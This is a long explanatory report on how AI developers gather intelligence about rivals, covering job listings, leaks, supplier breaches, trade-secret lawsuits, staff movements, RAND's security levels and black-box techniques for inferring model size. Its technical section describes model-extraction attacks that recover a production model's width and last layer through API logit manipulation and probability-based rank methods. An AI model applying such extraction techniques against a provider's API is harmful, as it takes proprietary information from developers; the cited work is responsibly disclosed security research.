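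The job advertisements were most informative about new products. OpenAI had 15 vacancies for a consumer device, including an engineer to build the camera system of a battery-powered portable product and a researcher to run transformer models on the device itself. It had another 21 for designing its own chips, while Anthropic had none for chip design. DeepMind's nine robotics vacancies suggested a humanoid robot with dexterous hands.

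Job listings revealed less about research. OpenAI's 21 chip vacancies made up 3% of its listings, which implies roughly 700 in all. Research accounted for 7%, or about 50. OpenAI wanted researchers for a team working on reinforcement learning with simulators and self-play, in which a model learns by competing or practising with copies of itself. Anthropic was hiring for a team called Universes, which builds realistic settings in which models practise long tasks. A competitor could infer that both companies expected further gains from reinforcement learning, as most people in the field already did, but could not have worked out a new attention mechanism from the listings.

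Denain and Hutcheson add that job advertisements show whom a company wants to hire, not whom it already employs. Twenty openings may be for a large team that is growing or for one that doesn't exist yet, and a single advertisement may lead to one hire, ten or none. Outsiders also struggle to tell whether a job is for an existing product or a new one. A lack of advertisements is even weaker evidence, since a company could recruit privately for a project it wanted to hide.

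Rumours travel mostly on the social network X. Axios' *We're waiting for AI models like they're Taylor Swift albums* described the usual route in August 2026. An account called "leo", with 34,000 followers, posts a leak, a larger account repeats it, and investors and writers add guesses until it is hard to tell the leak from the guesses. Some accounts investigate, for example by searching the code of apps and websites for the names of unreleased models. After an OpenAI employee posted about the company's programming tool, others used numerology to predict when Astra would come out.

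Most of these leaks concern names and release dates. The Information's report on Astra's looped design was much more useful to competitors, and the public replies from OpenAI staff made it far more credible than an ordinary rumour.

Developers also create rumours by testing unreleased models under false names on public sites, where users compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. In the spring of 2024 a strong model called "gpt2-chatbot" appeared on one such site, and OpenAI later confirmed that it had been testing versions of GPT-4o there. Google's image model "nano-banana" appeared the same way in August 2025. Competitors get a few weeks' warning of how good the next release will be, but they have to guess which developer made it.

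Accidents and break-ins can expose much more. AI Frontiers reports that in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications and obtained information about how its researchers design models. In January 2025 security researchers found a way into DeepSeek's databases, and that July a US government employee accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models. Someone with that access could have queried unreleased models but not read their weights. Nobody has shown that a rival developer took advantage of any of these incidents. The OpenAI case matters most because it exposed design information, which staff had discussed in ordinary conversations.

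### Suppliers and partners

Developers buy much of their training data from the same few companies, which recruit people to write example answers, grade models' responses and build practice tasks. The instructions for this work can reveal which abilities a developer is trying to improve and how it judges success. In June 2025 Meta agreed to pay about $14 billion for 49% of Scale AI, one of the largest suppliers, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. Reuters reported within days that Google, then Scale's biggest customer, planned to stop working with it. OpenAI also ended its work with Scale. Scale said it would remain independent and protect its customers' data.

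The customers' departure shows that they thought the risk worth avoiding, but it isn't evidence that Meta learned anything. Google and OpenAI may also have had ordinary commercial reasons, such as not wanting to fund a competitor's investment, and OpenAI said it had been reducing its work with Scale before the deal.

Changing suppliers did not remove the problem. Mercor, a start-up that recruits doctors, lawyers and other specialists to produce training data, was working for several leading developers when it suffered a data breach in 2026. WIRED reported that Meta paused its work with Mercor while investigating the breach. A breach at a shared supplier can expose material from several developers, including those whose own security is excellent.

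A developer can avoid this by employing the people who produce its data. Denain and Hutcheson counted 27 vacancies for such work at xAI and none at OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepMind, which suggests that the other three rely mainly on outside firms. xAI's choice has a small drawback, because competitors can now learn from its job advertisements some of what a supplier would have known.

Microsoft has a legal right to much of what OpenAI's other competitors have to guess. It began investing in OpenAI in 2019 and received rights to its technology in return. Under an October 2025 agreement, Microsoft may use OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or until an expert panel confirms that OpenAI has built artificial general intelligence (AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work), whichever comes first. The companies said in their announcement that these methods do not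 include model architecture or weights, and that Microsoft kept its rights to both.

Microsoft and OpenAI changed their agreement again in April 2026. According to Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm that analyses Microsoft's business, Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft now run to 2030 regardless of its technical progress, so the old condition about artificial general intelligence no longer affects them. The announced changes concerned exclusivity and money, so the time limit on research methods appears to stand.

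Microsoft also builds its own models and recruits from the other developers, so a direct competitor of OpenAI can lawfully see how OpenAI's models work. That right doesn't guarantee prompt access, though. In October 2024 the New York Times reported complaints by OpenAI staff that Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, had shouted at one of them because he thought OpenAI was handing over new technology too slowly. Companies also try to hire each other's researchers, partly because someone who understands a method can explain it much better than a document can.

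### How they react

The best-known reaction to a rival's product came in December 2022, three weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, when the New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red". It is fairly well established that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, moved several teams onto AI products, and Google announced its own chatbot in February 2023. The phrase "code red" is less certain, because Pichai later said in an interview that he had not issued a code red himself, although other people at Google might have used the words in emails.

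Google learned little about architecture from ChatGPT, because its own researchers had invented the transformer and it already had a conversational model, LaMDA, that it had chosen not to release widely. It did learn that a huge number of people wanted to use such a system despite its mistakes, which a company can fail to predict even when it fully understands a rival's technology.

The Information reported that Meta responded to DeepSeek in January 2025 by setting up four teams to study the Chinese company's models. Two were to find out how DeepSeek had made training and running the models so cheap, a third was to work out what data it had used, and the fourth was to consider how Meta might redesign its Llama models. The teams could study the weights and detailed papers DeepSeek had published, but these contained little information about the data.

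In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4, its first Llama models to use a mixture of experts, as DeepSeek's did. Meta's teams had started work less than three months earlier, and preparing and training a large model usually takes longer than that. Meta had probably chosen the basic design before they began, so they could have influenced the details at most. The Information's unnamed sources could establish that the teams existed and what managers had asked them to do, but only dated design documents from Meta could show that the work changed Llama 4.

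OpenAI declared its own code red at the beginning of December 2025, two weeks after Google released Gemini 3 to strong reviews. Journalists at the Wall Street Journal and The Information obtained a memo in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff to concentrate on improving ChatGPT and postponed other projects, including advertising and assistants for health and shopping. The memo is better evidence than usual because it records what he ordered and when, without depending on anyone's memory, though it doesn't show whether the order worked.

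OpenAI released GPT-5.2 about ten days after the code red. OpenAI executives said the model had been in development for many months, and ten days is far too short to train a frontier model. The code red may still have affected the launch date or the amount of computing power available for the model. Counting the days between a rival's release and a company's next one would therefore badly overstate how fast the company can respond.

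By the summer of 2026 Google was behind again. Fortune's *How stalled models, missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026) reported that Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed three release deadlines and that Google DeepMind had lost ground to OpenAI and Anthropic. Pichai reorganised the company's AI work, and Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, gave up daily control of the laboratory. Three DeepMind engineers blamed the delays on a failure to prioritise programming ability. They may have been defending their own preferred projects, and three people are a small sample of a large organisation. If they were right, the delays came from Google's priorities rather than from poor intelligence about its rivals, since anyone who paid for a subscription could see how well the competing models wrote code.

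## Court cases, hiring data and expert panels: knowledge that leaves with people

A developer that can't see inside a rival's models can hire someone who helped build them. The new employee may know which designs the old company tried, which ones failed and what it planned to do next, and can carry all of this without copying a file. American law lets people use the skills they learned in earlier jobs, but not their former employers' secrets. Outsiders can rarely tell which a new hire is using.

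### Why ideas are easy to carry

According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues at RAND, several properties determine how hard an algorithmic insight is to protect. A short idea is easier to memorise than a training system with tens of thousands of lines of code. An idea that hundreds of engineers need for their daily work can leak in more ways than an idea known only to a small team. The difficulty also depends on where the company keeps the idea and how much of it the product reveals. A rival would gain more from an idea that applies widely and will stay useful for a long time.

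The RAND researchers saw no strong link between an insight's value and how easy it is to protect. The idea behind the looped transformer is short enough that "run some of the layers twice" lets anyone who already trains transformers start experimenting. Making it work in a very large model also requires details such as which layers to repeat and how to keep the training stable. A researcher who changes jobs can supply those details and will notice when the new team is about to repeat an old mistake.

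### Where the law draws the line

Under US federal law, a trade secret is information that is valuable because it isn't generally known or easy to find out, and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*, a guide from the Boston law firm Beck Reed Riden, concludes that unpublished training methods and model weights easily meet this definition. General skill doesn't meet it, so an engineer who has learned to diagnose failing training runs can do so for any employer. But the exact settings that a former employer found through experiments costing millions of dollars are probably a trade secret, even if the engineer has them only in memory.

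Much of what a researcher knows lies between these cases. Someone who remembers that a particular design stopped working above a certain size could steer a new team away from it without explaining why, and perhaps without realizing it. The former employer might have a legal claim, but would have almost no chance of finding out.

Courts in some states can act before any harm occurs, on the theory that a person who takes a similar job with a competitor will inevitably use the old employer's secrets. California's courts reject that theory. Sarah Tishler, who litigates such cases for Beck Reed Riden, says they do so because it would turn an ordinary employment contract into a non-compete agreement, which California doesn't enforce. Tishler (2026) explains in *XAI V. OpenAI* that a company suing there has to show that the competitor itself acquired, disclosed or used a secret. Gilson credited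 this same openness to job changes for Silicon Valley's success.

### xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI

That rule decided the most prominent dispute so far between two frontier developers. On 24 September 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued OpenAI in federal court in San Francisco. According to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Escalates OpenAI Fight With New Trade Secrets Lawsuit* (2025), xAI alleged that OpenAI had hired at least eight xAI employees in a "hiring spree" meant to obtain xAI's secrets. xAI said OpenAI had targeted two engineers, Xuechen Li and Jimmy Fraiture, because they had access to xAI's source code, and had offered them large sums to steal it.

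xAI amended its complaint in October and listed what it considered secret. The list, as summarised in Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* and the firm's related posts, included the architecture and source code of its model Grok, its training methods and the way it divided work among its chips. It also included the cabling and cooling of its data centres, product plans and supplier prices. Architecture was one item among many, and a competitor would probably have found some of the business information just as useful.

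The accusations against the eight employees varied widely. Courthouse News Service's *OpenAI fends off xAi's claims of trade secret theft* (2026) describes an engineer who allegedly uploaded the company's entire code base to a personal cloud account, and another who allegedly copied files that included a recording of Musk discussing future plans. Two people had kept work chats on their own devices. One had tried and failed to open an internal xAI document after starting at OpenAI. In two cases, xAI didn't allege that the person had taken anything.

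OpenAI replied that it had never received or used xAI's secrets. It had offered Li a job on 28 July 2025 but withdrew the offer before he started, and it said Fraiture had deleted the files he copied before he joined. xAI had described a link from an OpenAI recruiter as an invitation to upload stolen code. OpenAI produced screenshots to show that the link led to a description of employee benefits.

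Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case on 24 February 2026. At this stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides whether they would amount to a legal wrong. Lin found that they did not show one by OpenAI. "Notably absent are allegations about the conduct of OpenAI itself," she wrote in the order, quoted in Daily Journal's *xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI dismissed with leave to amend* (2026). She accepted that several people had taken confidential information at around the same time, and that two of them had been exchanging encrypted messages with the same OpenAI recruiter. But she found nothing in the complaint to indicate that OpenAI had asked them to take the files, or that they had used any stolen secrets once they worked there.

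xAI objected that it couldn't have proof of such encouragement before discovery, the stage at which each side has to hand over documents. Lin was not persuaded, but she gave xAI until 17 March to improve its complaint. xAI asked for six more months to investigate. She refused, because a company should investigate before it sues, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026).

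The new complaint relied heavily on Li's job interviews. OpenAI had asked him about his past projects, and he had prepared a presentation with the words "confidential material" on its opening slide. On 15 June Lin dismissed the case again, this time without permission to refile. She regarded questions about past projects as a routine part of hiring and wrote that a ruling for xAI could "expose employers to liability any time they inquire about a candidate's past work" (quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff*, 2026).

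The presentation didn't help xAI either. *AI secrets*, an account of the ruling on the German technology site heise online, notes that xAI never alleged that Li had shown the slides to OpenAI. Even if he had, OpenAI wouldn't have known from the warning on the opening slide that stolen secrets were coming, because the warning might have referred to the confidentiality agreement he signed with OpenAI when he applied, or to internal information that fell short of a trade secret.

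The ruling establishes very little about whether xAI's ideas reached OpenAI. The case ended before discovery, so nobody searched OpenAI's code for xAI's methods or questioned its engineers in court. The ruling is more informative about what developers may lawfully do. A recruiter can ask applicants what they have been working on, and even a careful answer may reveal that a rival has a team studying a particular design. A company that interviews dozens of a competitor's researchers could learn a fair amount about the competitor's priorities without hiring any of them.

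Apple has also sued OpenAI, but that dispute concerns hardware.

### The cases against individuals

xAI had a stronger claim against Li himself. In xAI's *Complaint* (2025), filed on 28 August 2025, the company accused him of breaking his confidentiality agreement, misappropriating trade secrets, unlawfully accessing computer data and fraud. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025) reports xAI's account that Li sold about $7 million of company shares, resigned three days later and then admitted the theft in writing, with a criminal lawyer present.

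The FBI searched Li's home, car and hotel room the day before xAI sued. On 2 September xAI obtained a temporary order that required Li to hand over his devices and barred him from working at OpenAI until xAI had confirmed that its data was gone. Li then invoked his constitutional right not to incriminate himself, and Judge Lin, who also handled this case, ruled that he could do so one question at a time. The lawsuit and the FBI's investigation were still open in June 2026, so xAI's account of what he did remains an allegation.

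The order against Li also weakened xAI's later case against OpenAI. As Tishler points out, Li never started work there, so xAI could hardly argue that OpenAI had used his knowledge. A company that stops a leak early may therefore be unable to prove that one occurred.

The case against Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, went much further, because prosecutors brought it and a jury heard it. VOA Chinese's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) recounts trial evidence that he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023. During this time he discussed becoming the chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up, and he later founded another. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. The material dealt mainly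 with the chips and software that make up Google's AI supercomputers, so it would have been more useful for building a data centre than for designing a model.

In January 2026, after an 11-day trial, a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria acquitted him of espionage but upheld the theft convictions. Chhabria did not think the evidence proved that Ding had intended to work with the Chinese government. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the judge's description of the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". The US government nevertheless imposed sanctions in October on Ding's company and four entities connected with the investment firm MiraclePlus. Ding is appealing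 against the remaining convictions, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

Both men face accusations about files, and copying files leaves records. Investigators could still find Ding's uploads, and xAI could trace what Li had allegedly moved. A researcher who remembers a design and describes it to new colleagues leaves no such record. Court cases therefore overstate how much ideas spread through clumsy copying rather than conversation.

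### How a company could prove that a rival used its secret

When direct evidence is missing, a court can infer from a competitor's actions that it used another company's trade secrets. Beck Reed Riden describes a 2019 dispute between two self-driving car companies, WeRide and AllRide. WeRide's former chief executive and its head of hardware had allegedly taken its code and founded AllRide. Only ten weeks after one of them left WeRide, AllRide demonstrated advanced driving abilities that, an expert testified, nobody could have developed independently in that time. AllRide had also mounted its radar at the front of the roof, as WeRide did, although most competitors put it elsewhere. This evidence was enough for the court to issue a preliminary order in WeRide's favour. In another case, the software company Autodesk pointed to odd bugs that a competitor's product shared with its own.

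AI developers would struggle to use either argument. All the leading companies release better models every few months, so a sudden improvement is weak evidence of theft. Most of them also start from the same published designs, so a resemblance between two models proves little.

The law firm adds that theft is harder to prove because even the developers don't fully understand how their models work. This seems to be a smaller obstacle. Researchers struggle to explain why a trained model gives a particular answer, but the architecture and training procedure are written in ordinary code, which an expert could compare with the rival's code. The difficulty is getting a court to order the comparison, which Judge Lin's rulings make unlikely unless the company already has some sign that its rival received or used the secret.

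### Who moves where

Hiring data cover lawful job moves, which courts rarely examine. In August 2026 the British company Zeki Data analysed public information on 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies. Nolan reported in Fortune that the results showed Google DeepMind losing ground to its rivals. In the second quarter of 2023 it hired about twelve people for each one who left, but by the third quarter of 2026 that had fallen to two.

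| Company | Arrivals for each departure | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | about 12 | second quarter of 2023 |
| Google DeepMind | about 2 | third quarter of 2026 |
| Meta | 3 | 2025 |
| OpenAI | 5.7 | 2025 |
| Anthropic | 22 | 2025 |

Of those who left DeepMind in the year before the analysis, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Everyone in that 60% could tell a competitor something about how Google works, legally or not.

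A fast-growing company can lose many people even when arrivals far outnumber departures. Zeki estimates that OpenAI's research and engineering staff has grown by about 97% a year since 2022. A company growing at that rate, with 5.7 arrivals for each departure, would lose about a fifth of its starting staff in a year. The same calculation for Anthropic, which has grown by 152% a year, gives about 7%. These figures are rough because they combine a growth rate averaged over several years with a ratio from a single year. Still, they suggest that many people who know OpenAI's methods leave each year, even as the company grows.

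DeepMind probably ended up with more specialists in large language models and in models that handle several kinds of data, although Zeki also reported a net loss of expertise in these areas. Such specialists made up 19.2% of the people who left DeepMind and 15.6% of those who joined, but DeepMind was hiring at least two people for each one it lost. At two hires per departure, about 31 specialists would have joined for every 19 who left. The new specialists may have less experience, though, and know less about Google's past experiments.

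The analysis has large gaps. It depends on what people make public about their jobs, so it misses those who say nothing and may be late to record recent moves. Zeki also left out managers and executives, who often know the most about a company's plans. Job titles give little indication of what someone knew, since a departing engineer may have designed Gemini's attention layers or never seen them.

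Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, pointed out that DeepMind's losses coincided with its stricter rules on publishing. If the rules did drive researchers away, they partly defeated their own purpose, because a researcher who joins Anthropic can take more knowledge there than a delayed paper would have revealed. This would fit Bostrom's argument that scientists expect compensation for giving up publication. But the timing alone doesn't show how much the rules mattered, because current and former staff also gave Nolan other reasons, including cash offers from Meta and Microsoft, low morale, and shares in OpenAI and Anthropic that they expected to rise when those companies went public.

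### Noam Shazeer's move to OpenAI

Some people know far more than others, which a headcount doesn't show. In June 2026 Noam Shazeer, one of the leaders of Gemini, left Google for OpenAI. He was one of the eight inventors of the transformer, and the team credited him in a footnote to the 2017 paper with proposing the attention formula at the centre of the design. He had left Google once before, to found the chatbot company Character.AI, and returned in 2024 in a deal that reportedly cost Google about $2.7 billion.

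OpenAI already understood the transformer, but Shazeer could offer it years of experience in judging which changes to the design are worth trying. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* describes this kind of knowledge as very hard to steal, but a company can lawfully get it by hiring someone who has it. Shazeer also knew which designs Google had tested for Gemini and what it intended to test next. He isn't allowed to disclose those secrets, but he can't forget them when he decides what to work on at OpenAI.

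Shazeer's move is good evidence that OpenAI gained expertise in architecture, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI gained a particular secret. OpenAI's next model won't necessarily resemble Gemini, since he may have moved to try something Google wouldn't pursue.

Researchers also leave in groups. Nolan reports that John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, left for Anthropic within a day of Shazeer's departure, and that two other AlphaFold researchers soon followed. A team that moves together can bring working habits and shared knowledge of what failed, which no single member could fully pass on. Other researchers leave to found companies, some of which pursue different designs.

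### Paying people to wait

A developer can slow the spread of its knowledge by temporarily keeping former employees from joining rivals. Business Insider reported in April 2025, citing former employees, that DeepMind had bound some staff in Britain to non-compete agreements of up to a year and paid them while they waited. The agreements reportedly often lasted six months for people working on Gemini and a year for some senior researchers. Google said it used such agreements selectively. English courts can enforce them if they are reasonable, but Google can't rely on them in California, where many of its AI researchers work.

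In the invented example in which rivals have a 12% chance each month of obtaining any given idea, they would have nearly four fifths of a leaver's secret ideas by the end of a twelve-month wait. The leaver's general judgement would last much longer than the wait, so the company would mostly be paying to protect its current projects.

Besides adding salary costs, non-compete agreements can make it harder to hire. A researcher who expects to sit idle for a year while the field moves on has a reason to refuse the job or ask for more money. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director who had moved to Microsoft, wrote in 2025 that DeepMind staff contacted him every week in despair about their notice periods and non-competes. He was recruiting for a competitor and had good reason to publicise the problem, but some of them probably were unhappy.

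### What security experts fear most

Because so few leaks leave a record, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked 20 specialists in AI research, AI safety, hardware and security how a developer could lose its insights. Ten attended a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and the others took part remotely. The RAND team listed 44 routes by which secrets could leak, most carried over from an earlier study of how to protect model weights. Six were new and mainly concerned what people say or what others can see and hear.

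The experts judged whether each route was feasible for five types of attacker, from an amateur with $1,000 to a major state with up to $1 billion. The researchers combined the answers into scores from 1 to 5. Routes that depend on people or on careless procedures scored highly for every type of attacker. The experts worried about bribery, planted job applicants, and employees who say too much at a conference or to friends. They thought even the weakest attacker could exploit former employees, among other risks.

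The RAND researchers then described five levels of security, each meant to stop a stronger attacker and each including the measures below it.

| Level | Attacker it is meant to stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur with a few days and $1,000 | Basic computer security |
| 2 | A professional with a few weeks and $10,000 | Sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it; exit procedures for leavers |
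| 3 | Ten professionals with several months and $1 million, or an insider | Formal compartments; monitoring of staff behaviour; no personal devices for research |
| 4 | A hundred people with a year, $10 million and state support | Encrypted separation between compartments; limits on travel, remote work and social media |
| 5 | A thousand people with several years and up to $1 billion | Isolated buildings; nobody working across the most sensitive compartments; housing on site |

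Compartmentalization, dividing knowledge so that no employee has all of it, becomes stricter from level 2 upwards. The experts agreed that it was the foundation of any serious protection. It limits what a spy can steal and what an honest employee can take to a new job. Levels 1 and 2 cost little and resemble what many companies already do. Staff would begin to notice the restrictions at level 3, and levels 4 and 5 would change how the whole organisation works. Developers would probably need government help to reach the highest level, and some of the buildings could take years to prepare.

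AI research is particularly hard to divide up. Someone working on a new architecture needs to know how it affects training, which chips will run it and what the data team has learned. At level 5, nobody could work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments. In the earlier invented example, slowing research by one sixth cancelled out the benefit of halving leaks. Sealing off teams this completely could easily slow research by more than that.

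Participants disagreed about whether any company's ideas were valuable enough to justify such strict security, though hardly anyone disputed that it would be expensive. Those from conventional cybersecurity doubted the need for soundproof rooms and shielding against electronic eavesdropping, but most of those with an intelligence background considered both essential against a hostile state.

These scores measure what 20 people thought an attacker could do. They don't show how often anyone has done it, or that any developer has lost an architecture this way. A route that every expert considers feasible may be rare because most attackers have no interest in it, and people who work in security may be inclined to see threats. The emphasis on staff matches the court cases, in which the accused were all current or former employees. But employers check the downloads of staff who resign, so leaks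 by employees are also the ones they are most likely to find.

New tools could weaken compartments that work well today. The RAND researchers warn that an AI coding assistant with access to a company's entire code base might reveal one team's methods to another. A developer can fix that by limiting what the assistant can access, but it can't do the same for someone in Shazeer's former position, because a person who helps lead a whole family of models has to know what most of the teams are doing.

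## Technical measurement: what a rival's model reveals from outside

Anyone who pays for an account can send questions to a competitor's model and time its answers. These measurements mostly give clues to the model's size, which helps a rival explain a surprisingly good release. Nikolić pointed out in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (2026) that an outsider who doesn't know a model's parameter count can't tell whether it does well because of better algorithms, better data or sheer size.

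### Speed and price

A language model writes one token at a time. For each token, the chips have to read the model's active parameters, the ones used for that token, from memory. The memory's speed therefore limits how many active parameters a model can have at a given output speed. Suppose a company runs its model on eight chips that together read 26.8 terabytes a second, and a single user receives 200 tokens a second. The chips can then read at most 26.8 terabytes / 200, or 134 gigabytes, for each token. If every parameter takes up one byte, the model has at most about 134 billion active parameters. If each takes up half a byte, the limit is 268 billion.

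An outsider usually has to guess the hardware, and the estimate of a model's size depends heavily on that guess. A rack of 72 chips from Nvidia's GB200 line can read 576 terabytes a second from memory, according to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming*. At 200 tokens a second, that would allow a model of up to 2.9 trillion parameters. Real systems don't reach this limit, partly because the chips also have to exchange data with each other. Epoch AI's *Inference economics of language models* found that the time needed to generate each token grows with the square root of a model's size. By that rule, a model that runs half as fast as another on similar hardware is about four times as large, whereas a calculation based only on memory speed would make it twice as large.

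Serving many users together, known as batching, causes a different error. The chips read the parameters once and use them for everyone's next token, which makes each answer much cheaper. In a mixture of experts, however, different users' tokens go to different experts, so a large batch forces the chips to read nearly the whole model. Reiner Pope, a chip designer who used to work at Google, gives the example of DeepSeek V3 in the Dwarkesh Podcast interview *Reiner Pope*. V3 has 37 billion active parameters and about 700 billion in total. If the eight chips above had enough memory to hold it, they could send a lone user about 720 tokens a second, but each user in a large batch only about 38. Someone who estimated the active parameters from the slower speed, without accounting for batching, would get a number almost twenty times too high. The chips also read each user's stored conversation,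 which slows long exchanges further.

Providers can also have a small model draft the next few tokens and the large model check them all in one pass, so the large model reads its parameters once for the whole group. If three tokens pass the check on average, 200 tokens a second take only 67 readings, and the limit in the first example rises from 134 billion parameters to 402 billion. A looped transformer would probably lead outsiders to overestimate its size instead, since its repeated layers would make it run like a larger model.

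Price is a second clue to a model's size, because larger models cost more to run. *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (Erdil, 2024) used both clues to estimate the size of GPT-4o. OpenAI was serving it at 100 to 150 tokens a second for $10 per million output tokens, compared with at most 55 tokens a second and $30 for the older GPT-4 Turbo. Using a model of the cost of renting and running the chips, Erdil put GPT-4o at about an eighth of GPT-4's size, or 200 billion parameters, and warned that the figure could easily be off by a factor of two. The estimate also relied on a guess at OpenAI's profit margin and on a size for GPT-4 of 1.8 trillion parameters, which OpenAI had left out of its technical report. Erdil expected the next generation of models to be larger, and estimates from 2026 put several leading models above a trillion parameters.

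### Recovering a model's width

In 2024 two teams showed that a model's outputs could reveal one part of its architecture exactly. Before it picks a token, a language model gives a score to every token in its vocabulary, which may contain 100,000 of them. It calculates these scores from the list of numbers that its last internal layer has produced for the text so far. The length of that list is the model's width, usually a few thousand. If h is the list, z the scores and W a fixed table of weights, then

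z = Wh

Because h is so much shorter than z, the scores can't vary freely. In a model with a width of two and a vocabulary of five tokens, every set of five scores is a mixture of the same two patterns, so anyone who has seen two different sets can build all later ones by combining them. With a real model, researchers collect the scores for thousands of prompts, stack them in a table and find its rank, which is the number of rows that they can't build from the others. The rank rises with each new prompt until it equals the model's width. With Pythia 1.4B, an open model 2,048 numbers wide, it stopped rising at 2,048. Rounding errors add slight noise, so researchers look for the point where new rows add nothing beyond that noise.

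Carlini, Paleka and colleagues tried this on five OpenAI models with the company's permission and reported the results in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). OpenAI's API showed probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but it also let customers raise the score of any token they chose. By raising the scores of different tokens in turn, the researchers could work out the full set of scores.

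| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding it |
|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld at OpenAI's request | $200 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld at OpenAI's request | $800 |

OpenAI confirmed that all five answers were correct. Carlini and colleagues also copied the entire last layer of ada for another $4 and of babbage for another $12, apart from a mathematical ambiguity that outputs alone can't resolve.

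Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta independently found the same weakness and published an estimate of gpt-3.5-turbo's width in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024). They collected nearly 6,000 sets of scores, and the rank levelled off between 4,600 and 4,650. Because designers tend to choose powers of two, the researchers guessed that the true width was 4,096 and that about 500 faulty outputs had inflated the rank. Most known models of that width had around 7 billion parameters, so they thought gpt-3.5-turbo probably used about that many for each token, though a mixture of experts could have far more in total. The rank measurement was solid, but the width and parameter estimates each added an assumption. Outsiders couldn't check the width against the figure OpenAI had confirmed, because OpenAI had asked for that figure to be kept secret.

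A competitor would have learned fairly little from either study, because a model's width doesn't reveal how its attention works, how it routes inputs to experts or how its developer trained it. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini's team wrote that probably nobody could extend the method to a whole model, because it relies on the last step being a simple multiplication and the earlier layers are more complicated.

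The team warned the affected companies in December 2023. Google changed its API about three months later, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Both changes made it harder for customers to adjust scores and see probabilities in the same request. Anthropic's API was never vulnerable because it had not let customers adjust scores.

Most providers now show at most the probability of the chosen token. Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, showed that even this is enough to estimate a model's width. Their method, NightVision, uses strange prompts that spread the model's probability across many possible next tokens. It repeats each prompt until all the prompts have produced a large set of tokens in common. The probabilities of those tokens form a table whose rank gives the width. The delay before the first token of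 an answer then helps estimate the number of layers and parameters.

Ellis and colleagues tested NightVision on 32 open models whose dimensions they knew. Its estimates of width were off by 23% on average, and exactly right for four models. For models with more than 3 billion parameters, its estimates of depth and total size were off by about 53%. The method needs more than 200 billion tokens for a model with billions of parameters, which would cost about $2 million at GPT-4o's 2024 price of $10 per million output tokens. The restrictions therefore raised the cost of estimating a model's width from a few hundred dollars to a few million, and made the estimate less accurate. A frontier developer could afford this, but would learn more from a few months of a good researcher's time.

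### Estimating size from what a model remembers

A model has to store facts and famous passages in its parameters, so how much it can recall is another clue to its size. Nikolić took 37 well-known texts, such as *Hamlet* and the US Constitution, cut sentences short and asked models for the next word. Larger models recalled more. Nikolić then estimated the sizes of 19 open models that use all their parameters for every token, leaving each model's true size out of the calibration for its own estimate. Every estimate was within a factor of two of the true size.

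The method worked less well on mixtures of experts, for which it gives only a minimum size. The minimum was correct for all 16 such open models, but it ranged from 86% of the true size down to 11%. For Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro, which has a trillion parameters, the method could establish only that it had at least 111 billion. Many closed models are probably mixtures of experts, so the method is likely to be similarly imprecise for them.

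*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) estimates a model's size from how well it recalls obscure facts, such as the year a minor university opened. A model can't work out such a date by reasoning, so it must have stored it. Li put 1,400 questions to models and used the results from 93 open models to relate scores to size. Each tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points to the score. From this relationship, Li estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had about 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% range from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion.

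Even that range may be too narrow. Li's first version put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion. Two researchers who sign themselves Benjamin and Lawrence reran the analysis for a post called *Sanity checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes*. They found that Li's code rounded negative scores up to zero, contrary to the paper's description, and that about 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. Correcting both problems cut the estimate to about 1.5 trillion. They thought the core idea was sound, but they didn't trust their own figure either because the result was so sensitive to the scoring rules. Li's revised version stopped penalising wrong answers and dropped 89 questions, which produced the figure of 4.7 trillion.

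A model's willingness to answer also affects the estimate of its size. Li's estimates for Anthropic's Claude Opus fall from about 1.3 trillion parameters for version 4.6 to 236 billion for version 4.8. The newer versions decline to answer far more often, so Li doesn't think the model shrank.

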